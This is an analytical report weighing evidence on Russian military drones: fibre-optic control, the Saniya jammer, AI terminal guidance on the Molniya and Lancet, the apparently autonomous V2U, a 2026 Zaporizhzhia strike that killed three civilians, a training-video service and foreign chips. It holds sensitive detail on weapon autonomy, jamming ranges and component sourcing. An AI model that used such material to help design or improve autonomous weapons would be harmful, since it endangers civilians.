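Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, attributes up to 70% of losses of weapons and equipment in this war to drones, according to the Estonian service. The figure doesn't distinguish between types of drone, and there is much less evidence about particular Russian systems.

A fibre-optic drone is controlled through a thin cable that it unwinds as it flies, so radio jammers can't stop it. It also emits few radio signals for a detector to pick up. These advantages follow from the design and don't depend on a manufacturer's claims. Defenders have to shoot the drone down, stop it with a barrier or cut the cable. Bondar notes that the cable adds weight, which reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight. She gives no hit rates for comparing Russian fibre-optic drones with radio-controlled ones.

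For interceptor drones, the best evidence again comes from Ukrainian units, which reported that Rubicon's operators were getting better at bringing down heavy bomber drones. This confirms that a select group of pilots has used interceptors with some success, but not that an average Russian unit can do the same or that a newly announced interceptor works. Another ISW study, *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update, August 25, 2025* (Raynus, Yacht and colleagues, 2025), described Russian developers as still introducing and testing interceptors, thermal sights and lasers. Lasers have the weakest record of the three, because they have been tested but have had no confirmed effect in combat.

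Jammers have reached the front. In January 2024 the ministry posted a video of a T-80BVM tank near Pervomayskoye, in Ukraine, with a Saniya jammer on the cage over its turret. Savage (2024), writing for Janes, identified the jammer as a product of the Russian company 3MX. The company had planned to finish tests at the end of 2023 and then increase production, so this jammer may have been one of the first in service.

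Saniya is supposed to detect an FPV drone at up to 1.5 kilometres and jam it at up to 1 kilometre. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover the 500 metres between those points in 18 seconds and need another 36 to reach the tank. That is in principle enough time for an automatic jammer, but the result depends on whether Saniya covers the frequency the pilot is using, and the video of a tank carrying it doesn't show whether it does.

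More recent announcements often concern detection. In August 2026 TASS reported that more than 50 mobile fire groups in Crimea had received the Nabat V3, a drone detector from the Russian company Godrone. Rozouvan (2026), in *Russia deploys Nabat V3 UAV detectors to mobile fire groups in Crimea*, notes that the number of detectors is undisclosed. TASS's source for part of the story was a representative of the Centre for Unmanned Systems and Technologies, which also plans the technology parks. The groups may well have the detectors, but these only warn of drones, which someone must still bring down.

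## How autonomous are Russia's AI drones, and do they work?

Most Russian "AI drones" attack targets that a person has picked. The V2U and a recent version of the Molniya fly without a radio link and appear to select their own targets after launch. The evidence for this is fairly good and comes mainly from Ukrainian specialists who examined downed drones. There is much less evidence on how often any of these drones hit the right target.

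### What officials have claimed

In August 2023 Osadchuk, who led the directorate at the start of the full-scale war, said that AI would never be trusted to use weapons. A year later Yelistratov, the head of the ministry's AI department, said that Russia was ahead in the field. In October 2024 Belousov spoke of detachments with AI drones, and in June 2026 he was still talking about introducing AI into the forces, including for drones, according to Interfax. That November, Kommersant (2026) published an interview with Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister for digital and technological development, under a headline that described AI as a factor in military superiority. The newspaper also reported him as saying that some AI systems for analysing the battlefield were in combat trials.

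Belousov's statement about the detachments doesn't necessarily contradict Osadchuk. If the detachments' drones only had terminal guidance, a person would still have chosen each target. Belousov's statement therefore reveals little about how autonomous the drones were.

Yelistratov's claim is doubtful. Bondar notes that Russia's own national AI strategy names the United States and China as the leading powers, and that Russian developers mostly adapt foreign models such as Llama and Qwen. But a drone needs only a small program that can recognise a few kinds of object on a cheap computer, not a frontier model. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, argues that Russia has become a leader in such narrow military uses despite lagging in general AI. That may be right, but Ukraine, the obvious rival, has been developing similar drones.

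### Terminal guidance on the Molniya and the Lancet

The most widespread form of AI in Bondar's study is basic terminal guidance, a homing system that uses contrast and movement to track the target the operator chose, even if jamming cuts the link to the drone. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya, the foam drone that began in volunteers' workshops, have it.

Bondar explains that the software doesn't classify the objects it follows as armoured vehicles or particular weapons, so if the operator picks a decoy, the drone will presumably attack it. The software also helps only after the operator has locked on, so a jammer that breaks the link earlier can still defeat the drone. Ukrainian developers had a similar problem in 2024, when Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to stay connected to their machine-vision drones after launch, according to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution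 Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

Bondar doesn't compare the Molniya's results with and without the homing system. The nearest evidence is again from Ukraine, where a manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025. It normally worked on winged drones flying longer distances. Quadcopters were harder to bring within range of a target, moving targets caused trouble, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. The Molniya has wings, so it may avoid some of these problems, but Russian software could be better or worse than Ukrainian software.

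The more expensive Lancet has a similar aid. A Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature called "Ira" during the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, uses on civilian drones. IRRA analyses video during flight and marks things such as fires, floods and faults in power infrastructure. Bondar infers that the military and civilian versions share an architecture, which is plausible but based largely on the similar names and common manufacturer.

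ZALA says Lancets have hit fast targets, including Ukrainian Magura V7 sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a strike on a Magura doubted that the final approach was autonomous, because the Lancet manoeuvred more as if a person were steering it. They had only the footage and may be wrong, but so far the strike is poor evidence for Ira.

Earlier Lancets had problems. In footage published in January 2024, one locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. ZALA has since reportedly improved the sensors and retrained the software on more and better data. Neither this failure nor a manufacturer's selection of successful strikes is enough to estimate an error rate.

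### Kronshtadt's swarms

In 2021 Kronshtadt, the struggling maker of the Orion drone, presented Grom, a large combat drone that was supposed to direct up to ten smaller ones. The operator would plan the mission and choose targets, while software divided the work and reassigned it if the group lost a drone. The small drones shared the name Molniya with the foam drone, which was first reported about three years later.

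Bondar found no public evidence that Kronshtadt had fielded such a swarm, and the Ukrainian military personnel she consulted knew of none. In 2023 the company announced that it would develop swarm software with another drone manufacturer. Bondar takes this as a sign that its own attempt had failed. At the Army-2024 exhibition, Kronshtadt showed only a revised airframe for Grom.

Secrecy is a possible but weak explanation for the silence, because Russia has often tried unfinished weapons in Ukraine and a working swarm would be hard to hide from the people it attacked. The Orion's record also counts against Kronshtadt, since Ukrainian specialists who examined the wrecks found little sign of the computing power that onboard AI usually needs. Kronshtadt had also advertised AI assistance for the Orion's operators on the ground, but nobody can tell from the wrecks whether that existed.

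### The V2U

The V2U is a winged drone with attack and reconnaissance versions. Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon, and she has better evidence for this than for any of Kronshtadt's claims.

Her case depends heavily on the drone's communications. V2Us that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, which could have connected them to an operator. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link. Nobody could have steered these later drones after launch, and jammers had no control signal to block.

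A drone without a modem doesn't necessarily choose its own target, since it could fly to a programmed point and explode there, as many missiles do. But the V2U also has a camera, a powerful small computer and, reportedly, a neural network trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. A drone built only to hit fixed coordinates would have little use for such a network, though it could use the camera to navigate. Bondar's "likely" seems about right for the drones from late 2025.

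The best-known incident is weaker evidence. Bondar reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. She thinks the group chose its own targets. But V2Us still had modems in June and July, so the drones in May probably had them too, and an operator could have seen the vehicles on video and redirected the group. The drones may still have acted alone, since a modem can be switched off or used only to send data back. Bondar doesn't cite radio intercepts or onboard logs that would settle the question.

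The evidence of swarming is also uncertain. Groups of six or seven V2Us have flown in formation, and Bondar reports that when air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. She suggests that the drones recognise each other by coloured markings on their wings, but calls this "inferential". Drones with the same software and route might stay close together and react similarly to what they see without coordinating. Some groups could also have communicated by radio before the modems disappeared.

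ISW's paper, published on 2 June 2025, describes what is evidently the V2U. A Ukrainian radio expert had observed a group of six with coloured wings on 18 May. The drone reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator approving the final strike. Bondar, by contrast, writes that the V2U relies on contrast, shape and movement and does not classify what it sees in any deeper sense. Neither account gives reason to think it can reliably tell a civilian car from a military one.

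### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that an AI-controlled Molniya drone had caused the deaths. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and much of the other coverage repeat the Times investigation, so they don't independently confirm it.

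The newspaper relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), explains why they thought the drones were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, one of them unencrypted. On that computer they could see the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course, and code that they said showed what kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

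Readable code is better evidence of autonomy than a missing antenna, because it shows what the designers wanted the drone to do. But the code is not public, so outsiders have to trust the Ukrainian description of it. The reporters saw two other wrecked drones and photographed the Nvidia computer in each. The wreckage of the drone that exploded at the petrol station and killed the civilians does not appear in the article, so the evidence is stronger for this type of drone than for that particular one.

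Other reports from before the strike support the account. On 3 July, the Ukrainian news site DSnews quoted a specialist known as "Flash", who said Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. The same day, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new drones might escape conventional drone detectors. Before 6 July, Ukraine had also found a wreck with a camera and a computer but no antenna. These sources are also Ukrainian, but they described the drones before the strike, so they were not trying to explain its three deaths.

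The Ukrainian experts believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, where it picks something to hit, such as a propane tank. This is more autonomous than terminal guidance, because no person sees or approves the final target, but much less autonomous than a drone that searches a city for people to attack. In this case a person had apparently chosen the petrol station, and would bear much of the responsibility for attacking it.

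The drone also seems to have missed. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that it hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments. Other drones in the attack failed to detonate. The group evidently navigated to the area without a radio link, but it's unclear whether any drone hit the object its software had selected.

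Several reports call these the first deaths of their kind. They may be the first such civilian deaths that Ukraine has formally documented, but Bondar had already written in April 2026 that the V2U had caused civilian casualties. If the V2U really was autonomous, the Zaporizhzhia strike may not have been the first. Either way, Osadchuk's assurance that AI would never be trusted to use weapons no longer looks credible.

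### Is ISW's scepticism out of date?

ISW concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale, and that talk of an immediate revolution was premature. It did not count drones as fully AI-enabled if they could only lock on to a target a person had selected, so the thousands of Molniyas with basic homing don't contradict its conclusion.

Its own figures for the coloured-wing drone are a little hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. At that rate, they would have launched 900 to 1,500 in a month, compared with the roughly 400 Lancets they reportedly launched in September 2025. Either the rate was exaggerated or lasted only briefly, or the tests were already quite large.

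Part of ISW's judgement is now out of date. The modem-free V2Us and the Zaporizhzhia drones are strong evidence that Russia uses weapons that select targets, and by July 2026 Ukrainian observers were describing mass use over one city. ISW's doubts about reliability have held up better, because nobody has published a hit rate for these drones. Remotely controlled drones remain in wide use, including the fibre-optic ones that Russia expanded while machine vision was still unreliable.

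### The combat-video service

ISW also argued that Russia would need a large shared system to store and analyse data from the front, so that it could train drones to distinguish between targets. The ministry has since built something like this, a service announced on 12 October 2026 that gives drone developers access to video of FPV and other drones in combat. Shcherbinin said more than 40 organisations that train neural networks had connected to it, according to Zvezda (2026), the ministry's television channel.

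The service addresses a shortage of varied training video. A developer told Kommersant that training a drone takes thousands of good video examples of each type of object, which specialists have to label by hand, and that one company's own tests rarely provide enough variety. The ministry supplies prepared footage and a common labelling scheme. Developers then upload their results. The service checks these for completeness and format, and the ministry can use them to train its own networks.

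Private developers pushed for this access. Alexei Chadaev, head of the drone maker Ushkuynik, said in August that the military and the team that built the archive could see the footage, but other developers could not. He said Belousov had ordered a procedure for giving them access. He also said the archive held hundreds of terabytes, which the ministry has not confirmed.

The service should help, but it isn't evidence that any drone works. The 40 organisations use a database, and the ministry hasn't named a weapon they improved with it. Ukraine has a similar service, Avengers Labs, with more than 5 million labelled frames. The Ukrainian defence ministry says more than 30 defence companies were training models there by September 2026.

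It is also unclear which department runs the Russian service. Zvezda calls Shcherbinin the head of the project and credits the ministry's "specialists" with the labelling scheme, but neither it nor Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset for AI Training* names a department. The AI department would be an obvious candidate because Yelistratov had wanted it to keep a database of AI technologies, though that is different from an archive of combat footage.

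### Foreign computers in Russian drones

The hardware in Russia's AI drones is largely foreign. Bondar used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of foreign components from Russian weapons to identify 705 drone components that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies based in the United States made about 56% of these, including about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9%.

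These figures show which countries the foreign parts come from, but not how much of a drone's AI hardware is foreign, because the database covers only foreign parts. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI, so many of the 465 may do ordinary jobs. She classified parts by the location of the manufacturer's headquarters, not by their route to Russia. China matters much more as a route than as a manufacturer, and she describes it as the main channel through which restricted chips reach Russia.

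The Zaporizhzhia drones use an Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia, but buyers can get it on resale markets, as Ruberry (2026) points out in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. It costs a few hundred dollars. Russian developers may therefore have contributed mainly the software, the training data and the work of fitting everything into a cheap airframe.

### Who developed the systems?

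Bondar's case studies don't credit the directorate or ERA with any of these systems. The Molniya came from volunteers, and the Lancet from ZALA, which is linked to Kalashnikov. Kalashnikov was one of ERA's partners before the war, but that doesn't show that ERA worked on Ira, and the civilian origin Bondar proposes for the software makes ERA's involvement less likely. Kronshtadt developed a system for retraining drones' image recognition with the State Research Institute of Aviation Systems, not with the directorate or ERA.

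An unknown contributor could more easily have worked on the V2U, because Bondar doesn't name its developer. Meduza's account of the Zaporizhzhia strike also doesn't identify who turned the Molniya into an autonomous weapon. A military laboratory could have written the software in either drone. ERA's work on machine vision and autonomous drone control would have been relevant, but so would the experience of many private companies.
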